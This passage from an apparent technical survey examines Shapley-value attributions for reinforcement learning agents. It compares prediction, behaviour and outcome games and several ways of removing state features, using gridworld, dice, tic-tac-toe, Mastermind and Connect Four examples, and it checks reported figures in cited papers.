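An agent that could not see the feature would have to choose one action for both states, and it would expect 5 whichever it chose. The zero attribution for $V$ does not register this loss of 5, because the prediction game averages the values an agent obtains when it sees everything. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q(S,a) \,\Big|\, S_C = s_C\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

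This holds because, in every state, the best action is worth at least as much as any single action $b$. The average value of each state's best action is therefore at least the average value of $b$, even when $b$ is the action with the highest average. The two averages are then equal only when one action is best in all the matching states. In the dice game with neither die known, the average value of each state's best action is 0.66. The best single action is to keep both dice, which is worth 0.51 on average.

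Averaging the action attributions, weighted by the policy's probabilities in the state being explained, does not generally give the attribution of $V$. By linearity, the average is a Shapley value, but of a game whose weights stay fixed at that state's probabilities. In the two-state example, it gives the feature +5, whereas the attribution of $V$ is 0. Beechey and colleagues consider the same kind of average for attributions of action probabilities and say its interpretation is unclear.

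### Counterfactual Shapley Values

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a separate method for comparing actions, Counterfactual Shapley Values. They argue that SVERL and all other Shapley-based methods cannot explain why an agent prefers one action to another, although subtracting attributions in the action-value game already does this for the critic's estimates. Their basic characteristic function is

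$$v(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a),$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in the state and $a$ is an alternative. The function $Q^C$ is not a conditional average. For each coalition $C$, they train a new agent that observes only the features in $C$, and take the action values it learns. An "average" version replaces the single alternative with the mean over several. Both versions also exist for $V$, in which case they compare the values of the states that the two actions lead to.

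Retraining gives each coalition its own agent with its own policy, so a feature's contribution mixes its effect on the estimate with its effect on behaviour, and the attributions no longer explain the original critic alone. Shi and colleagues also set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero. The attributions then add up to the whole difference between two actions, which is easier to read than a departure from an average difference. But when they explain the value of a single action, an agent without any features would generally not learn zero. In the two-state example, it would learn a value of 5 for each action, while the method would credit the feature with all 10.

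They restrict the method to fully learned policies because, they argue, a partially trained agent's action values are inaccurate. They apply it to two gridworlds, FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes), Taxi (collecting and delivering a passenger), Minesweeper and a pendulum-balancing task. Each additional feature doubles the number of training runs, so on the 16-square Minesweeper board they merge the squares into three players, which reduces the number of coalitions from 65,536 to 8.

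In the first gridworld, moving right is the best action in every square that is not a goal. Shi and colleagues find that the column coordinate receives most of the credit for the difference between the best action and the others, typically 2 to 3 points, and conclude that it contributes more to the decision than the row. They use the $V$ version, which compares two squares the agent could reach next. When the agent moves right instead of staying put, those squares differ only in their column, so the column gets the credit, as expected. The agent would move right without knowing either coordinate, so neither is needed for the decision. Beechey and colleagues made this point a year earlier with their own gridworld.

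Some of the printed numbers also contradict each other. From the bottom-left square, moving right leads to the middle square of the bottom row. Elsewhere in the table, that square's row and column attributions are both 5.5. For this move, however, the table lists 4.3 and 6.8, which are the attributions for the centre of the grid. With the correct pair, the difference between moving right and staying put is 0 for the row and 2 for the column, the same as for the square above the bottom-left one. The table lists −1.2 and 3.2 instead, and Shi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the two squares to the different paths the agent takes from them.

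Some of the attributions also have the wrong sum. With $v(\emptyset) = 0$, they must sum to the value of the best action minus the value of the alternative, which cannot be negative. In one square of the second gridworld, they sum to −1.32. In one Taxi test state, the passenger is in the taxi at the destination. Dropping the passenger off gives a reward of 20, while trying to pick up again gives a reward of −10 and leaves the drop-off for later, so the values of the two actions differ by at least 10. The printed attributions sum to 0.5. For the average over all five alternatives, they sum to −1.5, which rescaling could not make positive. The results for the two FrozenLake states do not have these problems.

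In the gridworld tables, the method's attributions for the difference between two actions equal one action's attributions minus the other's, apart from rounding, as linearity requires. This agreement does not establish which features matter to a decision. Shi and colleagues judge the explanations by their own intuitions about each domain, and they ran neither a user study nor a test of whether the attributions reflect how the agent actually depends on its features.

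### Other ways to contrast actions

More recent work has mostly explained other quantities. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends Shapley explanations to image-based games with many actions, but attributes the policy's output instead of its action values. One of its three Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, and its attributions were negligible. For such an agent, the difference between two action values could still vary from state to state, so the attributions of that difference need not be zero. Rachum and colleagues formalise the question "why does the agent prefer a to a'?" for patterns of behaviour over many episodes. They propose adapting SVERL's performance explanations to answer it, but have not implemented a method.

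Other methods explain an action value by what the agent expects to happen next. *TalkToAgent* (2025) splits the value by reward component and by when the rewards arrive. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) subtracts what the agent has learned to expect after its second-best action from what it has learned to expect after its best. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) computes action values from predictions of meaningful future quantities, then uses integrated gradients, another attribution method, to measure how much each prediction contributes to a preference between actions. In the dice game, such methods could report that re-rolling makes a winning pair more likely, whereas a Shapley explanation credits the 3 now on the table.

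Contrastive explanations are not necessarily easier to use than complete ones. In the user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), participants often preferred complete explanations of a policy, and complete explanations never did worse than contrastive ones, at least when they were reasonably short. The study did not concern Shapley values, but its results are a reason to show both actions' attributions alongside their difference when there are only a few features.

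## Estimates, action choices and realised returns

In the prediction game, the agent always sees the full state, so the attributions cannot show what would happen if it had to act without a feature. Beechey and colleagues define two more games to measure this. The behaviour game divides the probability of an action among the state features, and the outcome game does the same for the return the agent actually collects.

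### Hiding features from the agent

For an action $a$ in state $s$, the behaviour game has the characteristic function

$$\pi_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a).$$

This is the same average as in the prediction game, but of the policy's action probability instead of the value estimate. It equals $\pi(s,a)$ when the agent knows every feature. When the agent knows none, it equals the share of all decisions in which the agent takes action $a$. As in the prediction game, the average is justified because, among all policies that use only the features in $C$, it comes closest to the original action probabilities in mean squared error.

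In one example, an agent circles clockwise around a grid of four squares, and each state has two features, the square's number and its colour. Squares 3 and 4 are green, and the agent moves north from square 3 and west from square 4. In square 3, the probability of moving north is 0.25 if neither feature is known, 0.5 if only the colour is known and 1 if the number is known. The Shapley values for moving north are therefore +0.625 for the number and +0.125 for the colour. The colour also has a value of +0.125 for moving west, although the agent never moves west from this square. Action probabilities sum to 1, so each feature's attributions sum to zero across the actions. If the action is continuous, such as a torque, the attributions explain the mean action instead of a probability.

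The outcome game lets the agent act on the averaged policy and records what it earns:

$$v^{\text{out}}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big], \qquad \mu(s',a) = \begin{cases} \pi_C(s,a) & \text{if } s' = s,\\ \pi(s',a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the local version of SVERL-P (P for performance), which Beechey and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent cannot see the features outside $C$ whenever it is in $s$, but it sees all features in every other state. Any change in the return must therefore come from a change in how it acts in $s$. When all features are known, the game's value is the true expected return $V^\pi(s)$, regardless of the critic's estimate.

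| | Behaviour game | Outcome game | Prediction game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity divided | Probability of action $a$ in $s$ | Expected return from $s$ | Estimate of the return from $s$ |
| Who lacks the feature | The agent, in $s$ | The agent, in $s$ | Whoever makes the prediction |
| Effect of hiding it | Different action probabilities | Different actions in $s$, and different rewards after them | A different average of estimates, with the agent acting as before |
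| Baseline | How often the agent takes $a$ overall | Return from $s$ when the agent has no features there | Average estimate over the agent's experience |

The baseline of the outcome game depends on the state, because an outcome attribution compares the agent in $s$ with a less informed agent in the same state. A prediction attribution instead compares $s$ with the agent's other states.

### All three games in one square

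A small gridworld from the 2025 paper shows how much the results can differ. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 is directly east of state 1, and state 3, state 4 and the goal are in a column north of state 2, in that order. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. If it moves into a wall, it still loses a point but stays where it is. The optimal policy goes east from state 1 and north from the other states, so the values of states 1 to 4 are 6, 7, 8 and 9. The agent never visits the fifth state. Half of the episodes start in state 2, so the agent spends 1/7 of its time in state 1 and 2/7 in each of states 2, 3 and 4.

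The features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. No other state the agent visits has the same $x$-coordinate as state 1, so $x$ alone identifies state 1. States 1 and 2 share a $y$-coordinate, and the agent is in state 2 twice as often as in state 1.

Suppose the agent is in state 1 and knows neither coordinate. It moves east with probability 1/7 and north, into a wall, with probability 6/7. Its expected return $r$ satisfies

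$$r = -1 + \tfrac67\, r + \tfrac17 \cdot 7, \qquad r = 0.$$

If the agent knows $y$, it moves east with probability 1/3, and the same equation with the new probabilities gives $r = 4$. If it knows $x$, it always moves east and earns 6. In the prediction game, the average value is 54/7 (7.71) when nothing is known and 20/3 (6.67) when $y$ is known.

| State 1 | Probability of moving east | Expected return | Average estimate |
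|---|---|---|---|
| Neither coordinate known | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| $x$ known | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $y$ known | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both known | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Attribution of $x$** | +0.76 | +4 | −1.19 |
| **Attribution of $y$** | +0.10 | +2 | −0.52 |

The two coordinate features raise the agent's return but lower the estimate of it, and both attributions are correct. They lower the estimate because they show that the agent is in the worst square it ever visits. They raise the return by 6 points because the agent uses them to choose which way to go.

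The return column is also much larger than the probability column, although the wrong move costs only one point. The reason is that the agent lacks its coordinates again every time it finds itself still in state 1. With nothing known, it walks into the wall six times on average before it happens to go east. If the features were missing for the next move only, the return would be a weighted average of action values, $\sum_a \pi_C(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$. The action values do not depend on the coalition, so linearity gives

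$$\phi_i^{\text{outcome}} = \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\;\phi_i^{\text{behaviour}}(a).$$

Moving east is worth 6 and moving north is worth 5, so the outcome attributions would be +0.76 and +0.10, the same as the behaviour attributions for moving east. The formula is exact for the full outcome game if the agent cannot come back to $s$ and every action is always available. Otherwise, repeated visits can make the outcome attributions several times larger, as they do here.

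The formula also explains why one feature can matter more than another to the agent's choice of action but not to its return. In a different gridworld from the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues found a state where $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best action, yet the two contribute equally to the return. Knowing $x$ also makes the worst action more likely, and the resulting loss in return offsets the benefit of choosing the best action more often.

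### Further cases

In the earlier example, a vehicle passes two road signs, each with a direction and a distance. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by routes of equal length. Direction and distance each receive +0.25 for the probability of turning right, 0 for the return and −0.25 for the estimate. At the other junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the episode with a return of −1 instead of 9. Each feature again receives +0.25 for the probability of the correct turn, but +2.5 for the return.

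The main example in the 2023 paper is a gridworld with two columns, two rows of ordinary squares and a row of goals above them. The best action in every ordinary square is north, and its value is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the middle row. The agent is in each of the four ordinary squares equally often, so the average value is 8.5. In the bottom-left square, learning $y$ lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8, whether or not $x$ is already known, so the attribution is −0.5 for $y$ and 0 for $x$. But the agent would go north and earn 8 with any combination of features, so every attribution is 0 in both the behaviour game and the outcome game.

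Tic-tac-toe provides the opposite case. The agent plays X against a perfect opponent and receives −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An optimal agent always draws, so $V$ is zero in every state and all nine squares receive zero attribution in the prediction game. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent loses unless it blocks. The squares holding those two marks receive the largest attributions in the outcome game, because an agent that did not see them would often play elsewhere.

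In Mastermind, both the policy and the value function vary across states. In the version that Beechey and colleagues use, the secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess. After a guess, the position clue gives the number of correct letters in the correct place, and another clue gives the number of correct letters in the wrong place. The agent opens with AA. If the position clue is 1, the code is AB or BA, and the agent tries BA and then, if necessary, AB.

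The efficiency axiom alone gives the features' total contribution at each stage. The opening position is worth −1 and makes up half of the states in which the agent decides. The position after a clue of 1 is worth −0.5 and makes up a quarter. In the remaining quarter, the value is 0 because the agent already knows the code. The average value is therefore −0.625.

| Position | Total for the chosen guess | Total for the return | Total for the estimate |
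|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board | +0.50 | 0 | −0.375 |
| After AA, position clue 1 | +0.75 | +0.625 | +0.125 |
| After AA and BA, code known | +0.875 | +0.875 | +0.625 |

On the empty board, only the empty squares in the row for the first guess matter. They receive positive attributions for the guess AA because they show that the game is just starting. Their attributions for the estimate are negative because an agent at the start still has mistakes to make, and their attributions for the return are zero because every opening guess is equally good. Beechey and colleagues describe the behaviour and prediction attributions as equal in magnitude and opposite in sign. This is true of their plots, which rescale the values, but the unscaled totals are 0.5 for behaviour and −0.375 for prediction.

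In the position after the clue, the clue has a large positive attribution in the behaviour and outcome games, because without it the agent would often waste a guess. It has a large negative attribution in the prediction game, because a clue of 1 leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of 0 would have left only BB. The position is still slightly better than average, so the combined attribution of the other features must more than offset the clue's.

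### Do value attributions bear on performance?

From cases like these, Beechey and colleagues concluded in 2023 that Shapley values of a value function have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". Their argument has four steps:

1. For every coalition, the prediction game uses the expected return of the original policy, which sees all the features.
2. An agent that could not see a feature would probably act differently.
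3. A different policy would in turn earn a different return.
4. The prediction game never evaluates this other policy, so it leaves out the consequences of removing the feature.

Steps 1 and 4 are true by definition. Steps 2 and 3 hold often but not always, as the gridworld with a constant best action and the first road junction show. Together, the four steps establish that a value attribution does not measure a feature's contribution to performance, but they do not establish the stronger claim that the two are unrelated.

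If the critic is accurate, the attributions for a state add up to the difference between the fully informed agent's expected return from that state and its average across states. In state 1 of the five-state gridworld, they add up to −1.71, and the agent's expected return from there is 1.71 below that average. The attributions also depend on the agent's policy, which determines both the value of each state and how often it occurs, so an agent that moved at random would have different attributions.

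One can also compare the two kinds of attribution state by state in that gridworld.

| State | Share of time | Outcome, $x$ and $y$ | Prediction, $x$ and $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | +4.00, +2.00 | −1.19, −0.52 |
| 2 | 2/7 | +0.33, −0.17 | +0.31, −1.02 |
| 3 | 2/7 | +0.08, +0.08 | +0.14, +0.14 |
| 4 | 2/7 | +0.08, +0.08 | +0.14, +1.14 |

The signs agree in three of the four states, where the agent spends 6/7 of its time. They agree because the $x$-coordinate of states 2 to 4 indicates both that the goal is fairly close and that north is the right way to go. But the signs disagree in state 1, where the features matter most to the return, and the sizes are a poor guide in every state. In state 4, for example, $y$ affects the estimate more than ten times as much as it affects the return.

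The 2023 paper supports its claim with a larger test, a random gridworld of 80 states in which the two sets of attributions differ persistently. This difference does not show that the attributions are unrelated, which would require something like a correlation close to zero. The paper's two main examples also depend on constant policies and constant value functions, which Beechey and colleagues acknowledge are uncommon.

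Their objection is still right about what one may infer from a value attribution. An attribution of zero is compatible both with a feature that decides half the return and with one that the agent does not need. In the two-state example from the discussion of action values, the feature that shows which action is worth 10 and which 0 has an attribution of 0 for $V$. In the outcome game it receives +5, because an agent without it picks each action half the time. If the same action is instead worth 10 in both states, both attributions are 0.

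Attributions of the difference between two action values recover some of the information about action choice that attributions of $V$ miss. In the tic-tac-toe position, blocking is worth 0 and any other move −1, so the difference is 1. On an empty board the same two moves are equally good, so the average difference is below 1 and the attributions must add up to more than zero. At least one square therefore has a positive attribution for the preference, although none does for $V$. Attributions of differences can also mislead. In the gridworld, north is always best, so the agent's position doesn't affect which action it should choose. The attributions for preferring north to west are correctly zero, but for preferring north to south, $y$ receives −0.5 in the bottom row. This is because moving south instead of north loses two points in the middle row but only one in the bottom row, where a wall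 stops the agent.

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues criticised value attributions as a failed explanation of performance. Their 2025 paper keeps the same formula but uses it to explain prediction, by identifying which features help someone predict the return. Prediction is now one of three targets of explanation, alongside behaviour and outcomes, and has its own axioms and optimality result. The person predicting need not use the same information as the agent. For instance, a vehicle may follow only the arrows on road signs, while a passenger uses the distances to estimate the rest of the journey. The distances then deserve credit for the passenger's prediction but not for the driving. Beechey and colleagues still warn against reading earlier applications of SHAP to value functions as explanations of behaviour.

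### What the outcome game assumes

The outcome game measures performance only under an assumption about how the agent would act with features missing, and the averaged policy is one of several options. It imitates the original agent as closely as possible but is not optimised for high return.

Suppose a single feature distinguishes two equally likely states, and the episode ends after one action. Action $a$ gives a reward of 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, while action $b$ gives 9 and 10. An agent that sees the feature takes $a$ in the first state and $b$ in the second. With the feature hidden, the averaged policy takes each action half the time. Its expected reward in the second state is −45, so the feature is credited with +55 there. A cautious agent without the feature would always take $b$ and get 10 in the second state, which would leave the feature with no credit. The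 outcome game can therefore credit a feature with preventing a disaster that a sensible agent would have avoided without it, because squared error between action probabilities weights catastrophic and harmless mistakes equally.

Beechey and colleagues do not use the best policy available without the feature because it solves a different optimisation problem and may have little in common with how the original agent would behave, particularly if the original was never optimal. They want a method that explains any given policy after training. The objection therefore does not refute their choice, but it limits what "contribution to performance" can mean, since the number compares the agent with a less informed imitation of itself.

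The averaged policy may also use information that the original agent ignores. Beechey and colleagues consider a vehicle that follows the arrow if it can see one and otherwise turns at random, ignoring the distance on the sign. At the junction where the turn matters, the Shapley values for this vehicle's return are +5 for direction and 0 for distance. Under the averaged policy, both are +2.5, because the vehicle meets each distance at only one junction and the policy can therefore select the correct turn from the distance alone. Both calculations use the same environment and the same behaviour when all features are visible.

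In tic-tac-toe, the averaged policy can assign probability to occupied squares, which are illegal moves. Beechey and colleagues set these probabilities to zero and rescale the others. Even an agent given no features therefore avoids every occupied square, so the outcome attributions leave out whatever the squares contribute by showing which moves are legal.

Another choice is where to hide the features. The local game hides them only in the state under examination, which isolates one decision but describes an unusual defect. A broken speed sensor would fail everywhere. For such cases Beechey and colleagues also defined a global version of SVERL-P in 2023, in which the agent follows the averaged policy in every state:

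$$v^{\text{global}}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big].$$

They then average the resulting attributions over the steady-state distribution to get one number per feature. Their motivating example is a driving agent. Seeing a pedestrian may matter a great deal in a few states, while road markings may matter a little in nearly all of them. Someone deciding which parts of a road system to improve needs to compare the overall importance of each.

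In the five-state gridworld, an agent that starts in state 1 and lacks both coordinates in every state earns −0.5 instead of 0, because it also wastes moves in later states. The attribution of $x$ in state 1 rises from +4 to +4.5, while that of $y$ stays at +2. Averaged over the agent's experience, the global attributions are about 0.86 for $x$ and 0.36 for $y$. The 2023 paper reports 1.43 and 0.64 for what appears to be the same gridworld. Both pairs rank $x$ above $y$, but the definition and the visit shares do not reproduce the paper's figures.

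The global version also has a mismatch in state frequencies. It uses the fully informed agent's visit frequencies both to weight states and to construct the averaged policy, but an agent without features would visit states at different frequencies. In the gridworld, it would spend half its time in state 1, compared with 1/7 for the original agent. It might also reach states that the original agent never visits, for which the conditional averages may not exist.

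Unlike prediction attributions, outcome attributions need not average to zero over the agent's experience. In the gridworld, even the local ones have means of +0.71 for $x$ and +0.29 for $y$. They therefore seem better suited to summaries, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether the means are useful. Outcome attributions are harder to obtain because the critic gives only the value for the full coalition. Beechey and Şimşek point out that each combination of a state and a coalition requires its own estimate of the return.

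### Recent work on policies

Several recent methods use attributions of the policy's output to build a simpler policy that people can read. Li, Siddique and Cao proposed one of them, SILVER, in 2025. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes how SILVER groups states by their attributions, locates the boundaries between the groups and fits a linear regression to the states at those boundaries. SILVER was designed for tasks with two actions, and Qian and Zhao extend it to more by querying the original policy for the correct action at each boundary state. ReShap, a later method by Qian and colleagues, drops the boundaries and fits the simple policy to all the states the agent visited.

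These methods explain action choices. They measure the simplified policy's return but do not attribute any return to the features. Both papers describe the earlier SVERL work as explaining the outputs of value functions, which is true only of its prediction game. Both also list a version of the characteristic function that averages actions instead of their probabilities. Beechey and colleagues had noted that such an average is not meaningful for discrete actions. For example, Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, and the average of actions 2 and 8 is action 5, which may be a move in an unrelated direction.

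Rachum and colleagues would keep the structure of SVERL-P but replace the return with a behaviour measure, which is any number calculated from the policy alone, such as how hard a robotaxi brakes near cyclists. They define such measures as averages over a fixed set of situations, and the choice of situations affects the Shapley attributions. If the measure is the average probability of braking over everything the agent normally encounters, every feature receives an attribution of exactly zero, because the averaged policy brakes as often overall as the original, whichever features are missing. Restricting the measure to situations with a cyclist nearby avoids this, since the averaged policy can brake more or less often there than the original.

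## Ways of removing a state feature

The uniqueness theorem does not specify how coalitions get their values. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list nine lines of work that apply Shapley's idea to models in different ways. They conclude that the results differ so much that uniqueness becomes meaningless. This slightly overstates the problem, because the theorem still holds for each characteristic function, but that does not mean a critic has only one set of Shapley values.

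The earlier two-column gridworld, with a value of 8 in the bottom row, 9 in the middle row and goals in the top row, illustrates this. Suppose the agent is in the bottom-left square and we replace each missing coordinate with zero. The columns are numbered 0 and 1, but the row numbering can start anywhere.

| Replacement for a missing coordinate | $v(\emptyset)$ | Attribution of $x$ | Attribution of $y$ |
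|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the squares the agent visits | 8.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Zero, with rows 0, 1, 2 from the bottom | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero, with rows −1, 0, 1 from the bottom | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| Zero, with rows −2, −1, 0 from the bottom | 0 | 0 | +8 |

In the last row of the table, the replacement puts the agent in a goal state, where the episode is over and the value is zero. All four pairs are correct Shapley values for the same value function in the same square.

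Sundararajan and Najmi attribute the difficulty to people reading the axioms as statements about the model, here the critic $V$, when the axioms actually constrain the characteristic function $v$. For example, under some removal rules, a feature that the critic never uses can still change $v$ and so receive credit despite the nullity axiom.

### Conditions on a removal rule

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise each feature's effect. A Shapley explanation of a value estimate fixes the last two, so only the way of removing features is left to choose.

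They set two conditions for such a rule. When only the features in $C$ are known, the output must not depend on the values of the others. When all features are known, the output must equal the model's own. LIME, a popular explanation method, can fail the first condition because it replaces a missing discrete feature in tabular data with a random value other than its current one. In the gridworld, hiding the row would always move the agent to the other row. The output would be 9 for an agent in the bottom row and 8 for one in the middle row, so it would still depend on the hidden row. The attributions of $y$ would be −1 and +1, twice as large as with an ordinary average.

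In reinforcement learning, one must also specify what the feature is hidden from. Hiding it from the agent gives the outcome game, and hiding it from an observer gives the prediction game. Hiding it from the critic changes only the critic's input.

In the earlier example with a risky action, the feature's credit depends greatly on how it is removed. If the agent cannot see the feature and follows the averaged policy, the feature gets +55 in the second state. If only an observer cannot see it, the observer still predicts 10, which is what the informed agent earns in both states, so the feature gets no credit. If the designer trains a new agent without the feature, that agent always takes the cautious action, which gives 9 in one state and 10 in the other. Its critic learns the average value, 9.5, and the feature gets +0.5 in each state.

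| Removal method | Who lacks the feature | Extra training | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder, such as zero | The critic | None | How does the estimate differ from the critic's output at the placeholder? |
| Reference state | The critic | None | Why is this state's value different from that state's? |
| Retraining | A new critic, and often a new agent | One run per coalition | What would a learner that never had the feature estimate? |
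| Masked training | The critic and agent, at random moments | One run, usually harder | What does a network accustomed to gaps estimate from the rest? |
| Averaging | An observer, or the critic's input | None for the critic | How does the feature change the average estimate? |

### Placeholders and reference states

Replacing removed features with a placeholder value takes the least computation, because each coalition needs only one call to the critic. Covert and colleagues find this approach mostly in methods for images, where zero usually means a black pixel. In a gridworld, zero can be a real coordinate. If the rows are numbered 0, 1, 2, an agent in the bottom-left square already has coordinates equal to the placeholder, so replacing them changes nothing and both attributions are zero whatever the critic has learned. Similarly, if "empty" is the placeholder in Mastermind, every attribution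 on the empty board would be zero, although the prediction game's attributions there sum to −0.375.

Setting a removed feature to a fixed zero violates what Sundararajan and Najmi call affine scale invariance, the requirement that a feature's attribution not depend on its zero point or units. In their example, zero degrees Celsius and zero degrees Fahrenheit are different temperatures, so using zero for "missing" would give different explanations in the two scales.

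Replacing a feature with a value outside its normal range, such as −1 for a coordinate that is never negative, avoids confusion with a real position. But Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent can't be expected to treat this value as missing information unless it was trained with it. Without that training, the network just computes an output from the unfamiliar number.

A reference state avoids the problem with the zero point. One picks a complete state $s^{\text{ref}}$ and takes each missing feature from it:

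$$v_s(C) = V\big(s_C,\, s^{\text{ref}}_{\bar C}\big),$$

where $\bar C$ contains the features outside $C$. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result Baseline Shapley. If someone renumbers the rows, the coordinates of the reference square change with them, and the attributions stay the same.

The attributions then explain the difference in value between two particular states. In the dice game, if the state is (3,6) and the reference is (1,1), the 3 receives 0 and the 6 receives the whole difference of +0.31. The 3 receives nothing because the agent re-rolls both a 3 and a 1, so a 3 is worth no more than a 1. If the reference is (6,6), the 3 receives −0.33 and the 6 receives 0. Someone who took the attributions for the (1,1) reference as general would conclude that the 3 does not lower the state's value.

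This dependence is also useful. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on everything they cannot change, such as age. Those features receive zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can act on. However, someone has to choose the reference, and readers have to keep it in mind. Mixing two states can also produce a combination that never occurs, such as a tic-tac-toe board with three Xs and no Os.

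When features are continuous, infinitely many attribution methods satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and nullity, even with a fixed reference. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only one that also satisfies affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity requires that if a function never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients, which sums the function's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input, satisfies a different set of axioms.

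They compare integrated gradients with Baseline Shapley on the minimum of two features, with actual values 5 and 1 and reference values of zero. Integrated gradients gives 0 and 1. They report 2.5 and −1.5 for Baseline Shapley, but their definition gives 0.5 each, because the minimum stays at zero until both features have their actual values. The reported numbers come from a different removal rule, which leaves the absent feature out of the minimum instead of setting it to zero.

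### Retraining without the feature

Shi and colleagues use retraining, in which a new model is trained for each coalition using only the features in it, and what the model learns is the coalition value. This can help a designer decide whether a vehicle needs a distance sensor, because it estimates what a learner would do without one. Retraining takes 511 further training runs for tic-tac-toe and 65,535 for Mastermind, which has 16 features.

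Retraining has a more basic problem as an explanation of an existing critic. Covert and colleagues note that the separate models agree with the original when all features are known, but their other outputs are not based on it. A second critic could use its inputs differently, give the same estimates in every full state, and still be explained by the same retrained models.

The result also depends on the learning algorithm, even if the designer leaves the agent's behaviour alone. Take the two-column gridworld, where the agent always goes north, and train a critic that sees neither coordinate. If it averages complete returns, half of its records are 8 and half are 9, and it learns 8.5, as in the prediction game. Most practical critics instead correct each estimate using the next one. Half of all moves cost one point and lead to another ordinary square, and half reach a goal for a net reward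 of 9, so such a critic learns the value $w$ for which

$$w = \tfrac12(-1 + w) + \tfrac12 \cdot 9, \qquad w = 8.$$

A critic given only $x$ learns 8 for the same reason. The attribution of $y$ is then 0 in the bottom row instead of −0.5, and +1 in the middle row instead of +0.5.

Retraining the agent without a feature may change its policy, and Beechey and colleagues warn that training on partial observations may not converge. In the five-state gridworld, the agent has to go east once and then north. An agent that sees neither coordinate and always takes the same action never reaches the goal from state 1, because either direction eventually leads it into a wall. Without discounting, its expected return is not finite, so the Shapley formula has no baseline.

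### Training with masked inputs

A designer can avoid thousands of training runs by training a single network with randomly hidden features. A code for "missing" replaces the hidden features often enough for the network to learn what it means. Covert and colleagues point out that this distinguishes masked training from using a plain placeholder, even when the code is zero in both cases. They add that a network trained this way with squared error approximates a conditional average of its target.

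*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) removes state features in Connect Four by hiding the colours of pieces. In this game, two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four. The network receives three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the first player's pieces, the second player's pieces and the open squares. Setting a piece's entry to zero in both colour grids hides its colour. An open square still has a 1 in the third grid, so the input distinguishes hidden pieces from open squares and always shows which moves are legal.

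They trained three agents by self-play. One always saw every colour. For the other two, they drew a new fraction at each turn and hid the colours of that share of the pieces, chosen at random. The fraction was at most 50% for the agent PI-50 and up to 100% for PI-100. They then tested all three agents, with every colour visible, against a program that simulates many games before each move. They also counted how many of the 41 moves in a game between two perfect players each agent predicted.

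| Agent | Win rate, 500 simulations | Win rate, 2,000 simulations | Perfect moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 97% | 91% | 39 |
| PI-50 | 79% | 50% | 39 |
| PI-100 | 68% | 33% | 29 |

Masked training therefore produced weaker players, and an explanation of PI-50 does not explain the stronger agent. The study also supports the warning about placeholders. As Wäldchen and colleagues hid more colours, the full-information agent's play declined towards a random player's level. PI-50 received the same zeros but still played better than random with every colour hidden.

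To check attributions against a known answer, they collected 500 final positions from self-play in which the agent gave a winning move a probability of at least 90%. The three pieces that the move completes should be the most important. For PI-50 they used "partial Shapley values", which count a piece's contribution only when at least half of the pieces precede it in the random order. In at least 75% of positions, two or more of the three highest-ranked pieces were correct.

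Including the smaller coalitions made the results worse, even for PI-100, which had trained on them. With more than half the colours hidden, PI-100's action probabilities were essentially random on many boards. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that such positions have no well-defined best move, and that the part of the training objective that favours evenly spread probabilities was too weak to compensate. Training on masked inputs is therefore not enough unless the objective also determines what the network should output for them.

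They also compared attribution methods by having them play each other. Before each move, a method selected half the colours to reveal to PI-50, which chose a move from this partial view. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. Three methods did best, about equally well: DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values layer by layer through the network; guided backpropagation, a modified gradient; and an optimiser that searches directly for a small set of pieces that preserves the agent's choice. Ordinary gradients and two related methods were weaker, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy inputs, was worst.

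The tournament did not include the directly sampled Shapley values. In the test on final positions, they found fewer of the correct pieces than DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and even the plain gradient. Neither test measures exactly what Shapley values are meant to measure. The tournament rewards choosing a good set of pieces, but Shapley values can rank two pieces highly when both carry the same information, even though the second adds little to the set.

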